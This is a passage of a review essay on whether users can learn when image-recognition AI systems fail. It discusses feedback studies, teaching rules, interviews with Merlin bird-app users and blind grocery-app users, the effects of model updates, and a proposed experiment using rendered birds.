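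The study had no comparison group that hadn't used the tool, so the 60% may reflect what students would have guessed anyway. Students also found some errors more easily than others. The tool sorted videos into matches and non-matches, and for most searches the matches were fewer and quicker to check. A student who watched only the matches would find videos in which the tool had wrongly identified a pineapple, but would miss those in which it had failed to detect one. The researchers suspect that this is why the order had no measurable effect on estimates of the tool's weaknesses.

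Someone who first tries a bird app on the robins and blue tits at her feeder may likewise trust it too much when she later points it at a bird in a dark hedge. If her first subject is a half-hidden warbler, she may give up on an app that would have worked well in the garden. Later experience may not fully correct these first impressions. Nourani and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which early errors reduced people's reliance on a system, while later errors reduced it only temporarily.

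### Nobody varied the four conditions

None of the studies by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, Bos and colleagues, and Glasgow and colleagues varied occlusion, clutter, lighting or pose. The kitchen study varied which objects the tool had to recognise. That is closer to testing whether people can learn that a bird identification app is bad at warblers than whether they can learn that it is bad at partly hidden birds.

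A few comments suggest that participants were looking for rules about conditions such as hidden animals, crowds and dark streets, which some of the photographs must have shown. One person who had received feedback in the question-answering experiment thought the model was right when the animal's face was visible, but was "really not sure". That rule concerns pose and occlusion, and people could apply it to any photograph. Another participant, who had received feedback and an explanation, concluded that the model could count small numbers of people but not large groups. A third found "no rhyme or reason" in the results. In the baseball experiment, people mentioned blurred photographs, the field of view and the players' positions.

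Such comments show which rules occurred to people, but not whether the rules were correct or improved anyone's predictions. To find out, the researchers would have had to compare predictions for photographs that showed an animal's face or a crowd with predictions for the rest. The published results combine all the photographs.

The systems in these experiments were also much weaker than today's. The question-answering model was wrong on about 42% of the test photographs, so each participant saw roughly 20 errors in ten minutes. Someone using a good 2026 vision-language model on clear photographs might need months to see that many. Those errors may also no longer reflect the crude habits that made the older model's answers predictable.

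## Does telling people the failure conditions work better than letting them find out?

A developer can test a bird app on thousands of labelled photographs and find patterns in its errors that a single user would never see enough examples to notice. The developer could then tell users what to watch for. Users seem to need this help, because feedback alone produced at most a small improvement in the baseball experiment. Researchers have tried to teach people such patterns with chosen examples, edited images, heat maps and written rules.

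### Chosen examples

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk when to trust a simulated AI that answered questions about passages of text. Workers attempted each example, then learned whether they and the AI had been right. They also saw what similar questions had in common and wrote down a lesson about whether to trust the AI on such questions.

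To choose the examples, the researchers assumed that people judge a new case by its similarity to cases they remember. Let *K*(*z*, *z_i*) be the similarity between a new case *z* and a remembered example *z_i*. The lesson from that example applies if

*K*(*z*, *z_i*) > *γ_i*

where *γ_i* is how similar a case must be before the person uses the lesson. If no lesson applies, she falls back on what she believed before the teaching. A birdwatcher who sets *γ_i* too high after an error on a wren behind a branch will distrust the app only on wrens behind branches. If she sets it too low, she will distrust it on every bird near a tree.

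About half of the participants worked out where the AI failed, and they did better on the task than the others. That doesn't prove the lesson helped them, because attentive people are probably better at both finding patterns and answering questions. The other half missed the pattern, even though the researchers had built it into the AI and chosen examples to reveal it.

### Edited images and heat maps

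An edited image can show what changes a system's answer. Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits*, used software that erased an object from a photograph and filled the gap with plausible background. Participants saw a question about the original photograph and a question-answering system's answer to it. Most groups then saw two more examples of its answers. All participants then predicted whether the system would answer the same question correctly for a new photograph.

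| Extra examples | Right answers trusted (%) | Errors foreseen (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4 | 45.6 | 58.0 |
| Random photographs and questions | 78.3 | 46.3 | 62.3 |
| Edits based on where people look | 73.1 | 54.5 | 63.8 |
| Edits based on where the system "looks" | 77.2 | 42.8 | 60.0 |
| Real photographs with a different answer | 85.9 | 43.8 | 64.9 |

Each person made 20 predictions, so if nobody took part twice, there were about 280 people in each of the first four groups and 128 in the last.

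Alipour and colleagues conclude that controlled edits teach people more than random examples do. But the best edits beat random examples by only 1.5 points, which is less than two standard errors even if all the predictions were independent. The edits helped people foresee more errors but also made them doubt more right answers. Real photographs had nearly the opposite effect.

Those doubts would be costly with the invented bird app, which gets 900 of 1,000 photographs right. Under the factory game's payoffs, people with these rates would earn about 1,900 cents after seeing the best edits and 2,190 after seeing real photographs. They would earn 2,000 by accepting every answer.

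The edits removed objects but did not vary occlusion, clutter, lighting or pose. A bird app could instead take a clear photograph of a robin, darken it or paste leaves over it, and show how its answer changes. This would separate the effect of darkness from that of leaves, which a user can't easily do with photographs of a hedge at dusk. None of the teaching studies covered here tried this.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that heat maps of what influenced an answer made no significant difference to how well people predicted failures, though in a study by Yang and colleagues, heat maps helped participants guess a classifier's label. A heat map covers one answer, so the user has to work out what it implies about the next photograph. If the map highlights the branch instead of the bird, she has a reason to doubt that answer, but she still doesn't know how often branches cause errors.

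### Written rules

In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) asked people to find traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from cars. An object detector gave its own answer, with a confidence score and a box around any light it found. A program searched for groups of similar photographs on which people should have relied on the detector more or less than they did, and a language model then described each group in words.

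The lessons covered ten groups of photographs. For each group, participants judged an example and learned whether they and the detector had been right. They then read a description of the group and advice to use or ignore the detector, and could look through more photographs from the group. Other participants practised on examples with feedback but received no rules. Each condition had 50 people, and each person judged 20 photographs.

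| Preparation | Correct judgements with the detector's help (%) |
|---|---|
| Fact sheet only | 77.2 |
| Fact sheet and examples with feedback | 80.4 |
| Fact sheet, examples with feedback and written rules | 82.6 |

Only the group with rules did significantly better than the group with just the fact sheet, but this doesn't show that rules work better than examples. The rules and examples groups differed by 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so the difference could easily be chance. The two groups also saw examples chosen by different programs.

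The rules were vague. One covered "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which fits almost any photograph taken from a car. People may therefore have learned something simpler, such as to use the detector more. People who had the lessons took its answer on 25.5% of photographs, compared with 16.5% for those who had only the fact sheet. In their comments, they mentioned relying on it when visibility was poor.

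This is the opposite of the birdwatcher's rule, but it may have been sensible. Blur lowered the detector's accuracy from 84% to 78%, but it also made the lights hard for people to see. Someone who can judge the image herself needs to know when the system is more accurate than she is. The birdwatcher can't name the bird even in good light, so poor visibility gives her no reason to trust the app more.

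The fact sheet was more precise. It listed the detector's accuracy as 90% for photographs with more than five traffic lights, 62% for those with one to four and 86% for those with none. People could hardly use these figures, because they first had to know whether the photograph contained a traffic light.

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested warnings about species that an AI often confused. Participants sorted 30 photographs into ten kinds of bird, in groups of about 25 people who worked alone, with a simulated AI, or with the AI and written warnings. The AI correctly identified only 40% of the photographs of cactus or house wrens and 20% of those of red-bellied or red-headed woodpeckers, but 95% of the others. Each warning gave the rate at which the AI confused the two species and appeared beside the photographs it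 applied to.

On the woodpeckers, people who saw the warnings did better than people who saw only the AI's labels. People who worked without the AI also did better than those who saw only its labels, which suggests that the warnings helped mainly by stopping the AI from misleading people. On the wrens, the warnings made no significant difference. Across all the birds, people who saw the warnings were significantly more accurate than people who worked without the AI, but not significantly more accurate than people who saw only its labels.

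A warning also helps only if people have a better way to decide, since knowing that the AI may be wrong doesn't tell them the right answer. In another of the tasks, participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Warning them that the AI was often wrong about very short reviews, or those with many exclamation marks, did not make them more accurate on such reviews.

In the bird task, the software placed each warning on the right photographs, so nobody had to recognise a wren to know that the warning applied. A real app could similarly attach warnings to its answers. Whenever it answered "willow warbler", it could add that it often confuses this species with the chiffchaff. The birdwatcher could use this warning without recognising either bird, though she would need a field guide or a recording of the song to identify the bird.

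People can also learn the same rule from experience. One participant who saw no warnings noticed that the AI usually got the broad kind of bird right but could get the species wrong. Cabrera and colleagues also found that people who saw warnings improved over the session in the bird and review tasks, so people may still need practice to use a written rule.

### Where teaching can break down

Mozannar and colleagues also taught people about the errors of GPT-3.5, a language model, on multiple-choice exam questions, but the lessons didn't help. People who used the model's answers scored 74.4% with the lessons and 75.0% without them. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) looked for the step in the teaching that had gone wrong. They studied language models and text questions, but teaching people when a recognition system fails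 involves the same steps.

There must first be a pattern worth teaching. Stringham and colleagues judge a group of questions *G* by two numbers. If *W* is the set of all questions the model gets wrong and *C* the set it gets right, then

coverage = |*G* ∩ *W*| / |*W*|

error ratio = |*G* ∩ *W*| / |*G* ∩ *C*|

A group's coverage is the share of all errors that fall in it. Its error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. A group counted as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning that the model got at least a third of the group's questions wrong.

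In the invented bird example, the app misnames 60 of 200 partly hidden birds and makes 100 errors in total. The rule about hidden birds therefore covers 60% of the errors, but its error ratio is 60/140, or 0.43, which is just below the cut-off. Stringham and colleagues stress that the right cut-off depends on the stakes. With the factory game's payoffs, overriding the system is worthwhile once more than 20% of its answers are wrong, which is an error ratio of 0.25. The rule about hidden birds exceeds that ratio, so it would be worth teaching.

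Patterns did exist in the language models' errors. For GPT-3.5, all five mathematics subjects in the exam collection passed the cut-off. So did two health subjects, which accounted for 36.7% of its health errors. On a separate collection of school mathematics problems, five skills passed for GPT-3.5 and accounted for 37.6% of its errors. Only one skill passed for the stronger GPT-4o, and it accounted for 11.2% of that model's errors. If image recognition is similar, developers of better systems will have fewer rules to teach, and those rules won't cover most of the remaining errors.

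The next step is to find patterns in the errors. Stringham and colleagues gave the models' errors to several automatic methods and checked whether the methods could recover the groups already known to be difficult. Another language model scored the resulting descriptions from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The method behind the traffic-light rules never averaged more than 3.25, and descriptions that scored 3 often left out something essential. Giving GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common worked better, with average scores of up to 4.47. For errors in abstract algebra, this produced a description that named field extensions and cyclic groups, while the older method produced "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning".

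People have already proposed the birdwatcher's four conditions, so a developer only has to label which test photographs show them and count the errors. Automatic discovery could be harder with images than with text. The traffic-light method gave its language model written descriptions of the photographs. A caption such as "a wren on a fence" doesn't mention that a post hides the bird's head, so a program that reads only captions can't discover that the hidden head matters.

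Companies may not search very hard for a model's failures either. For *fAIlureNotes*, Moore, Liao and Subramonyam (2023) interviewed ten designers, researchers and product managers with experience of AI products. The interviewees seldom searched for failures before release, partly because of the time it took, and several relied on user feedback and error logs afterwards.

People then have to match the rule to a new case. Stringham and colleagues taught 20 people the same automatically generated rules that Mozannar and colleagues had used for the exam questions. Before and after the lesson, participants went through 20 questions and said whether they would use the model for each one, would not, or were uncertain. Their accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on "global facts", a subject the rules mentioned, and from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics.

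Participants' accuracy fell in four subjects that the rules did not mention. On moral scenarios it dropped from 64% to 12%. Participants had learned that the model did well on questions "related to sociology" and seem to have counted moral questions among them. They expected the model to fail on 16 of these questions before the lesson and on only 3 afterwards. On machine learning, accuracy fell from 50% to 8%, probably because people applied a rule that the model was bad at mathematics.

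Even if people learn a rule and apply it correctly, the outcome measure may not show it. Mozannar and colleagues measured how many exam questions people answered correctly with the model's help. People got 52.8% right without help, while the model alone got 72.9%. Someone who correctly suspected an error often had no better answer to give. The birdwatcher is worse off because she may have no answer at all. Her share of correctly named birds could stay the same however well she predicted the app's errors.

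Stringham and colleagues therefore measured whether people could anticipate where the model was likely to fail, which is close to failure prediction. Of the 20 participants, 18 improved, and the average gain was statistically significant and large compared with the differences between people. The average gain was 20 points for participants without a graduate background in computer science and 11 for the others.

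The result is encouraging, but participants answered the same questions before and after the lesson, and no control group answered them twice without it. Part of the gain also came from questions that matched none of the rules. Participants were supposed to recognise that no rule applied, which they could not do before seeing the rules. Accuracy on these questions rose from 0% to 63%. A simple average over the other 14 question subjects still shows a gain of about 10 points. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, recruited after a pilot in which few crowdworkers seemed to understand the task.

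### How much of the bird must be hidden?

The failure condition "the bird is partly hidden" should be easier to apply than "questions related to sociology". Users can check it by looking at the photograph, without having to decide which academic subject a question belongs to. They also don't need to know the species, as they would for a rule about chiffchaffs. The rule should be easier to remember too, because most people already have a rough idea of why a hidden bird is hard to identify.

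But most wild birds have a twig or a blade of grass in front of them, and the rule doesn't say how much of the bird has to be hidden. To see how much this vagueness could matter, suppose that the app's 60 errors on hidden birds consist of 11 errors on the 110 birds that are less than a quarter hidden, 20 on the 50 that are between a quarter and a half hidden, and 29 on the 40 that are more than half hidden. The payoffs are the same as in the factory game.

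| Birds she counts as hidden | Answers overridden | Errors avoided (of 100) | Error ratio | Earnings in cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | – | 2,000 |
| Any with something in front | 200 | 60 | 0.43 | 2,400 |
| More than a quarter hidden | 90 | 49 | 1.20 | 2,620 |
| More than half hidden | 40 | 29 | 2.64 | 2,420 |

With the best of these cut-offs, she earns 620 cents more than she would with no rule. If she reads the rule too strictly or too loosely, she loses about a third of that gain, even though she understands the condition and can see it in every photograph.

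A percentage in the rule would help only if the user could estimate it by eye. "Check the answer if you can't see the head" may be easier to apply, if tests confirm that the app relies on the head. A developer could also add two photographs to the rule, one with just enough of the bird hidden to justify checking and one with slightly less hidden. These would show the user the boundary, *γ_i*, that Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag's participants had to work out.

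The other conditions need different kinds of help. A user who reads "often wrong at night" knows what time the warning covers, but not whether it applies to a floodlit harbour or to a phone that brightens the picture before she sees it. She also doesn't know how often the system is wrong, so she can't tell whether the risk justifies opening the field guide. Clutter has no obvious cut-off, and a pair of photographs that shows how much is too much in a hedge may not help with a flock on a mudflat. For unusual poses, the developer would probably have to show which poses are normal for each kind of bird.

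## What do users learn in everyday use, and does it survive an update?

In the experiments on feedback, participants found out within seconds how the system had done on each photograph. When an app names a bird that then flies off, the birdwatcher may learn later from a better-informed friend whether the name was right, or she may never find out. The company behind the app can also replace the recognition system without telling her, and some of what she has learned about the old one may then be wrong.

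### Birdwatchers who use Merlin

The closest real case to the birdwatcher argument is Merlin, a free app from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. For *Humans, AI, and Context*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 Merlin users for about an hour each. All but one used the app at least once a week. Seven knew little about birds, seven had years of experience or worked with birds, and six were in between.

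Most of the users in Kim and colleagues' study thought Merlin, a bird-identification app, was right nine or ten times out of ten. The researchers consider this realistic because in 2016 one of the app's developers put its accuracy at about 90% for good-quality photographs. The users may therefore have learned how often the app is right overall, but some had other reasons for their confidence. One assumed that an app with so many users must be accurate. Three of the seven novices said they knew too little about birds to judge its accuracy.

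Six users described rules for deciding when to doubt an answer. Some doubted Merlin when it named a species rare in the area. Others doubted it when it named a bird that people find hard to tell from others, such as one of the many small species birders call "little brown birds". Both rules require some knowledge of birds, which isn't part of the birdwatcher argument, and neither concerns the quality of the photograph.

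The rule about rare species makes sense even if the app is very accurate. Suppose one photograph in 1,000 shows a certain rare warbler, which the app always recognises, and the app also misidentifies 1% of all other birds as this warbler. In 1,000 photographs, it will name the warbler about 11 times and be right once. Someone predicting failure without seeing the app's answer would miss this warning. Merlin can take place and season into account, so it may already correct for much of this.

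The interviewers could not tell whether the rule about little brown birds was right, because they had no access to Merlin's models. They point out that users expected the app to make mistakes where people do, although other research has found that people and recognition systems make different mistakes.

One user was much more like the birdwatcher Chandrasekaran and colleagues imagined. *Help Me Help the AI* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2022), based on the same interviews, quotes this person's routine for choosing photographs. The user left out pictures that were blurred or in which something blocked the bird, and looked for side views in acceptable light. The user also brightened pictures with too little contrast, or raised the contrast, before giving them to Merlin. These habits cover occlusion, pose and lighting, and the user said they came from personal experience with the app.

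This shows that a user can come up with most of the proposed failure conditions through ordinary use. It doesn't show that the conditions cause Merlin's errors or that this user could predict them, because the study recorded the user's beliefs but never compared them with the app's results. The user also had a few years of birding experience and knew the basics of AI. Birders like clear side views too, so the user's preference for them could have come from birding rather than from using the app.

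Habits like these also keep users from getting more evidence. A user who never submits a photograph of a half-hidden bird won't see whether the app can identify one, so if she overestimated the problem at the start, she has no way to find out.

Other users instead looked for Merlin's limits. Four tried to fool it with sounds that didn't come from birds, including their own impressions. Two changed a recording or removed the location to see how this affected the answer. Someone who edits a photograph in this way can discover an error without knowing the species. If the app calls a bird a chiffchaff in the original picture and a willow warbler after she brightens it, at least one answer is wrong. She still doesn't know which, and if the app gives the same name both times, both answers could be wrong.

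### How they checked the answers

Users checked Merlin's identifications in several ways. Some compared their photograph with the app's reference pictures, looking at details such as the shape of the bill. If the app had identified a bird by its song, they tried to see it. Others asked friends or online groups, and one used lists of local bird sightings to look for experts. Four users disregarded answers they couldn't confirm.

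These methods catch some errors much more easily than others, and they give a birdwatcher the least reliable feedback on the photographs she most needs to learn about. Even a novice can see that her photograph of a duck doesn't match the reference picture of an owl. But if the app calls a willow warbler a chiffchaff, the reference picture will look almost exactly like her bird, and the comparison will probably reassure her. Another birder could correct her, but may find a blurred or half-hidden bird just as hard to name.

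Most of these users acted on their doubts by checking Merlin's answers. None described an ordinary situation in which they had decided not to use Merlin, which is free to try, and they could ignore its answers. They were more cautious when the interviewers asked whether they would recommend it for identifying a sick bird that a vet could not name. One thought Merlin had probably not been trained on pictures of sick birds. Another pointed out that sick birds are often young, and young birds are harder for everybody to identify. Both predicted failure from something visible, but nobody tested their predictions.

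Fourteen of the 20 users wanted explanations of Merlin's answers so that they could learn to identify birds themselves. This could make a study of long-term users hard to interpret, because someone who catches more of the app's errors after two years may have learned when it fails or may have learned the birds. Only knowing when the app fails would help her with a species she has never seen.

The sample also included only active users, so it missed people who had given up on Merlin, perhaps because it kept failing on their photographs.

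### What unnoticed errors do to the lesson

A user who doesn't notice an error will probably count the answer as correct. This could distort what she learns about, for example, the invented app that misidentifies 60 of 200 partly hidden birds and 40 of 800 clear ones.

| Errors she notices | Apparent error rate, hidden birds | Apparent error rate, clear birds |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 30% | 5% |
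| Half of them, on both kinds of photograph | 15% | 2.5% |
| 20% of those on hidden birds, 90% of those on clear ones | 6% | 4.5% |
| All of those on hidden birds, none of those on clear ones | 30% | 0% |

In the second row, she correctly learns that the app is six times as likely to fail on hidden birds. But her estimate of 15% for those birds is below the 20% at which overriding pays in the factory game, so she would accept every answer and miss the 400 cents that the rule about hidden birds could have earned her.

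The third row assumes that users discover errors more easily when the bird is in full view, as is often the case. Twigs and leaves have the same effect on the app as before, but someone could use it for years and conclude from her own experience that they make little difference.

In the last row, she already believes that hidden birds cause errors, so she checks the app's answers only on those photographs. She finds plenty of errors and takes them as confirmation, but she would have found errors on clear birds too if she had looked. Her belief is right in this example, but she would collect the same sort of evidence if it were false and the app failed equally often on both kinds of photograph.

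She could avoid these distortions by checking some answers of each kind and counting only those she has checked reliably. If she checks 40 answers on hidden birds and finds 12 errors, she has a fair estimate of the error rate, 30%, even if she leaves many other answers unchecked. But people who use an app for pleasure are unlikely to keep such records.

### Blind users

In Hong and Kacorri's study, blind and low-vision people used an app to identify groceries and judged after each answer whether it was correct. The app was right on 76% of the trials, and participants missed about half of its errors. After one round with all the items, they repeated the task in a different order.

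Participants accepted 96% of the app's correct answers (on average, they accepted about 21.8 and rejected 0.8). When they missed an error, they were certain or very certain in 84% of cases that the app was right. Judging an answer in this way is easier than predicting a failure, because participants heard the answer and had the object in their hands.

Touch helped them find some errors. Diced tomatoes feel different from chicken broth when someone shakes the container, so a participant could tell when the app had confused the two. Touch doesn't reveal when the app has confused ordinary and diet cola, because the cans have the same shape and weight. Like the birdwatcher with her two warblers, a blind shopper can notice when the app confuses things that are obviously different, but not things that are nearly the same.

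Practice made participants faster but no better at noticing errors. Their average time per judgement fell from 6.8 seconds to 4.2 in the second round, but they were less sure of their answers. The published procedure includes no step for telling them whether they were right, so there was little reason for them to improve.

Some participants did notice errors when the app's answers were inconsistent, though they couldn't always tell which answer was wrong. The items included two flavours of the same fizzy water, and one participant realised that something was wrong when the app called both cans apricot. Another heard a different name for the same item in the second round and stopped trusting either answer.

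Interviews held before the task suggest that people discover little about errors in ordinary use. The 12 participants described using eight apps, for a total of 20 person-app pairs. In nine pairs, the person never checked the results, and in six, the person reported never encountering an error. Hong and Kacorri warn that participants may have missed some errors. One participant said she wouldn't know if Microsoft's Seeing AI app was wrong.

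Errors were easier to notice when an app read text aloud, because users could hear that a sentence was garbled. One participant had found that these errors followed patterns, and could often work out which numbers the text really contained. Another used garbled text as a sign that the photograph was bad. Both were learning about the system's failures from its answers. That works for a letter from the bank but not for a single word such as "oregano", which can be wrong without sounding garbled.

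### Learning about a photograph without seeing it

The app in this study also answered "Don't know" when its confidence in the best label was below 0.4, or when its confidence was spread too widely over several labels. Participants then took another photograph. The app gave this answer 216 times, and Hong and Kacorri recorded what participants did each time.

| What the participant did next | Times |
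|---|---|
| Turned the object to show another side | 119 |
| Moved the camera to show another side | 29 |
| Moved the object to another place | 23 |
| Held the object differently | 17 |
| Changed the distance to the camera | 11 |
| Changed nothing | 10 |
| Something else | 7 |

None of the participants knew much about machine learning, but most of their changes made sense. A tin with its ingredients list facing the camera is in an unusual pose, at least for software that has learned what the front looks like. A participant could get rid of clutter by moving an object to another place, and one hid the background behind a sheet of paper. The researchers also looked for changes in lighting but list none.

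"Don't know" is useful because it comes immediately and the user doesn't need to know the right answer. She can turn the tin, try again and hear whether the app now names it. If turning the tin helps repeatedly, she has learned something about when the app works, even though she never saw the photographs. But the name may be wrong, and she may learn only how to make the app answer. The birdwatcher would have the same problem if her app asked for another photograph whenever it was unsure.

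Apps can also describe the photograph before they interpret it. One participant took a picture of a person only after Seeing AI announced that the face was centred. Another used a document scanner whose tone gets louder and steadier as the camera's position improves. Kim and colleagues describe an older example, VizWiz, which let blind people send photographs and questions to sighted workers. Many photographs were blurred, tilted or badly lit, so its developers added prompts about light, centring and distance.

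With such prompts, a blind user can find out which flaw is present, which few of Garg and colleagues' respondents felt sure about. She can then correct the flaw and see whether the answer changes. She can also use what she knows about the room. Three of Hong and Kacorri's participants looked for places with plenty of natural light, and a user can feel that a table is crowded when she puts a tin on it.

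### When the system changes

Users who have learned a system's weaknesses can suddenly lose that advantage when an update changes the system. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, mention that after a 2023 update of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, one driver's car suddenly swerved towards the median of a highway and the driver had to take over. Several other drivers reported similar problems. Drivers, unlike birdwatchers, can't miss this kind of error, but one swerve isn't enough for them to work out which condition caused it. Mohanty and colleagues don't say whether the software misread the road or saw it correctly and steered badly.

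An update that makes a system more accurate can still make the person and the system perform worse together. The new version may get more answers right overall but make new errors where users had learned to trust the old one. Bansal and colleagues studied this problem in a separate 2019 paper on updates in human-AI teams.

For example, suppose the company behind the invented bird app releases one of two updates, A or B. Both reduce the errors on the 200 hidden birds from 60 to 10, but B also raises the errors on the 800 clear birds from 40 to 64.

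| Version | Right answers (of 1,000) | Earnings if she overrides answers on hidden birds | Earnings if she accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 900 | 2,400 | 2,000 |
| Update A | 950 | 2,400 | 3,000 |
| Update B | 926 | 1,920 | 2,520 |

A user who keeps to her old rule gains nothing from update A, because the app improves only on birds for which she ignores it. She could earn 600 cents more by dropping the rule, but she has no reason to unless she learns that the app has improved. The Merlin user who submitted only clear, unobstructed pictures would be in the same position.

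Update B is worse for her. The app is more accurate than the old version, but she now accepts 24 more wrong answers and earns 480 cents less, whereas someone who had never learned the rule would earn 520 cents more than before.

She would need a lot of experience to notice the new errors. If she took 800 photographs of clear birds with each version, she could expect 40 errors with the old one and 64 with update B. Chance alone would often change the difference by ten errors either way, so even if she discovered every error, she could be only fairly sure that something had changed.

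### Do people notice an update?

Mohanty and colleagues tested whether people can tell when a face-recognition model has changed. They used a copy of the search page from Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website that helps people identify soldiers in old portraits. The user supplies a portrait, the model lists similar faces, and the user decides whether any shows the same person.

The 252 participants each completed eight searches. For each search, the software chose at random between a Microsoft model from 2017 and a better one from 2021. Participants didn't know which they were using. After every search but the first, they judged whether the model was the same as in the previous search.

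Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed 48.87% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They reported a change in 57% of the cases where the model had changed and 62% of the cases where it had not. They could not detect changes, and they tended to believe that the model had changed whether or not it had.

The old model returned an average of 378 faces per search, and the new one returned 20. When participants compared two searches, they saw how many results each had returned, but differences in that number did not significantly affect their judgements. They relied on how accurate each search had seemed. Since the portrait usually changed from one search to the next, the difficulty of the face could make the old model look good or the new one look bad.

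Yet participants rated the new model as more accurate without knowing which one they were using. On a scale from −100 to 100, they gave it an average of 34, compared with 18 for the old one. People could therefore respond to the quality of the results without recognising that the system had changed.

The better model seemed to help people only a little. Participants found 56% of the correct matches in the list with the old model and 63% with the new one. With both models, about 81% of the matches they chose were correct. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that people did not make full use of the improvement.

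But this measure leaves out a large part of the benefit, because it counts only matches that the model had put on the list. In a separate test of the models alone, the old one found 54% of the true matches and the new one 76%. If these figures also hold for the participants' searches, people found about 30% of all the true matches with the old model (0.54 × 0.56) and 48% with the new one (0.76 × 0.63). An unnoticed update can still help considerably if the user doesn't need to change anything to benefit.

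The study is limited evidence about whether people learn when a system will fail. Eight searches are few, and participants could check each match by comparing the two faces, which the birdwatcher can't do with a species she doesn't know. Participants also judged whether the model had changed, not when it would fail. Someone might miss an update and still predict errors well if the pattern of errors stayed the same.

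### Conflicting theories about two models

In a second study, Mohanty and colleagues followed ten experienced users of the real website for two weeks. The website had added the new model beside the old one, and users could switch between them. Users knew which model was which but weren't told how they differed. Each user investigated ten portraits and wrote down which model had been more useful for each. They chose the new model for 54 portraits, the old one for 27 and both for 19.

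In their diaries, users offered theories about some of the conditions in the birdwatcher argument. One user thought that poor light, low resolution and large beards hampered the old model much more than the new one. Two others thought the old model gave too much weight to hats. Users disagreed on other points. Some thought the new model was better at matching eyes and ears, while another preferred the old one because it seemed to use more of the face.

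The researchers didn't test the theories about light and beards, but the diaries give some reason to doubt them. Two users described the old model as slower, although both models took the same time to return results. One of them explained that the old model produced far more results, so the scrolling may have felt slow. These regular users knew about the update and could run the same portrait through both versions, but they still didn't agree on what had changed. Most updates give users a much poorer opportunity to learn.

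### Does old knowledge carry over?

In contrast to all this, Chandrasekaran and colleagues remark that people who could predict one question-answering model could also predict another. They base this on informal studies and don't say how much the two models differed.

The finding is plausible for similar models. Chandrasekaran and colleagues attribute several of their model's habits to its training data, such as its tendency to answer "yes" to yes-or-no questions and "white" to questions about colour. A second model trained on the same data would probably have some of the same habits, and a person who had noticed them in the first model could use that knowledge again. The classifiers that Liu and colleagues compared had many errors in common, which also supports the finding.

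Larger changes to a model can make what users have learned outdated. Someone who had learned to distrust an older classifier on overturned objects would have been right for years, then wrong after her app switched to a model like Gemini 1.5. If people score the same on two models, it could also be because they brought the same general expectations to both and learned little about either. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare them with people who had practised on neither model.

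Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed familiarising users with the system at major updates. Judging by the diaries, a label such as "new model" is probably not enough for this. Mohanty and colleagues recommend that developers explain what an update changes for the user. The developers of a bird app could, for example, tell users that it now recognises partly hidden birds almost as well as fully visible ones.

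Without such an announcement, a user could test the app herself with photographs of 20 partly hidden birds that an expert has identified. The old version should get about six wrong, and either update only about one. If she found two errors or fewer, she could be fairly confident that the app had improved, because that would happen about 92% of the time with either update and 4% with the old version. But she would learn almost nothing from 20 photographs of clear birds about the harm done by update B, which raises the expected number of errors only from 1 to 1.6. She might need hundreds of photographs to detect that change.

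## What experiment would show that people have learned the failure conditions?

Suppose someone who has used a bird app for a year correctly predicts that it will fail on a half-hidden bird. She may have learned this from the app's mistakes, or she may have found the bird hard to see herself, believed from the start that software needs clear pictures, remembered the photograph, or expected the app to fail often. None of the studies so far can separate these explanations for occlusion, clutter, lighting and unusual poses.

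Researchers could test this by letting people practise with one of two systems that have the same overall accuracy. System X fails mostly on hidden birds and unusual poses, while system Y fails mostly in cluttered scenes and poor light. Everyone then predicts failures on the same new pictures. People who judge by their own eyesight or old beliefs will make the same predictions whichever system they practised with. Only people who have learned from the errors will expect failures when leaves hide a bird after using system X, and when the picture is dark after using system Y.

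In the factory game, Bansal and colleagues similarly gave different players equivalent rules, such as errors on red squares for one and on blue circles for another, because some features are easier to notice than others. With systems X and Y, the main result is the difference between the two groups.

### Sixteen pictures of every bird

Each bird should appear with every combination of the four conditions present or absent, which makes 2⁴ = 16 pictures. One shows the bird in full view, in an ordinary pose, in good light and against a plain background, and another has all four problems. Each condition occurs equally often with and without the others, so a participant can find out which one causes errors. This would be harder with photographs of hedges at dusk, where occlusion, clutter and poor light tend to occur together.

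Researchers can't pose a wild willow warbler for such a series, but a computer can draw the bird from a 3D model. *PUG* (2023) used a video-game engine to make 215,040 pictures of 70 animals, with every combination of 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four surface textures and four camera angles. If a system recognises an elephant on a road but not the same elephant in a museum, the background must be the cause. The animal pictures in *PUG* don't vary light or occlusion, so researchers would have to make new ones, but each takes about a second to draw.

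The conditions must not interfere with each other. If the picture is too dark, nobody can see whether a leaf covers the bird, so the dark versions should be dim but not black. The clutter should be beside and behind the bird, because objects in front would hide it. The leaves should cover about the same share of each partly hidden bird, but not always the same part. Before the experiment, other people could sort the pictures by condition to check that all four are visible. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) removed 3D objects that looked unrealistic before making its test pictures, which would be sensible here too.

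Computer-drawn birds may differ from photographs in ways that affect a recognition system. Researchers could repeat the experiment with photographs of real objects from a collection such as *OLATverse* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It contains about 9 million photographs of 765 objects, taken by 35 cameras under 331 separately controlled lights. It also records each object's outline, so researchers could cut the object out and place it in a cluttered scene or behind a branch.

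### Two systems with real weaknesses

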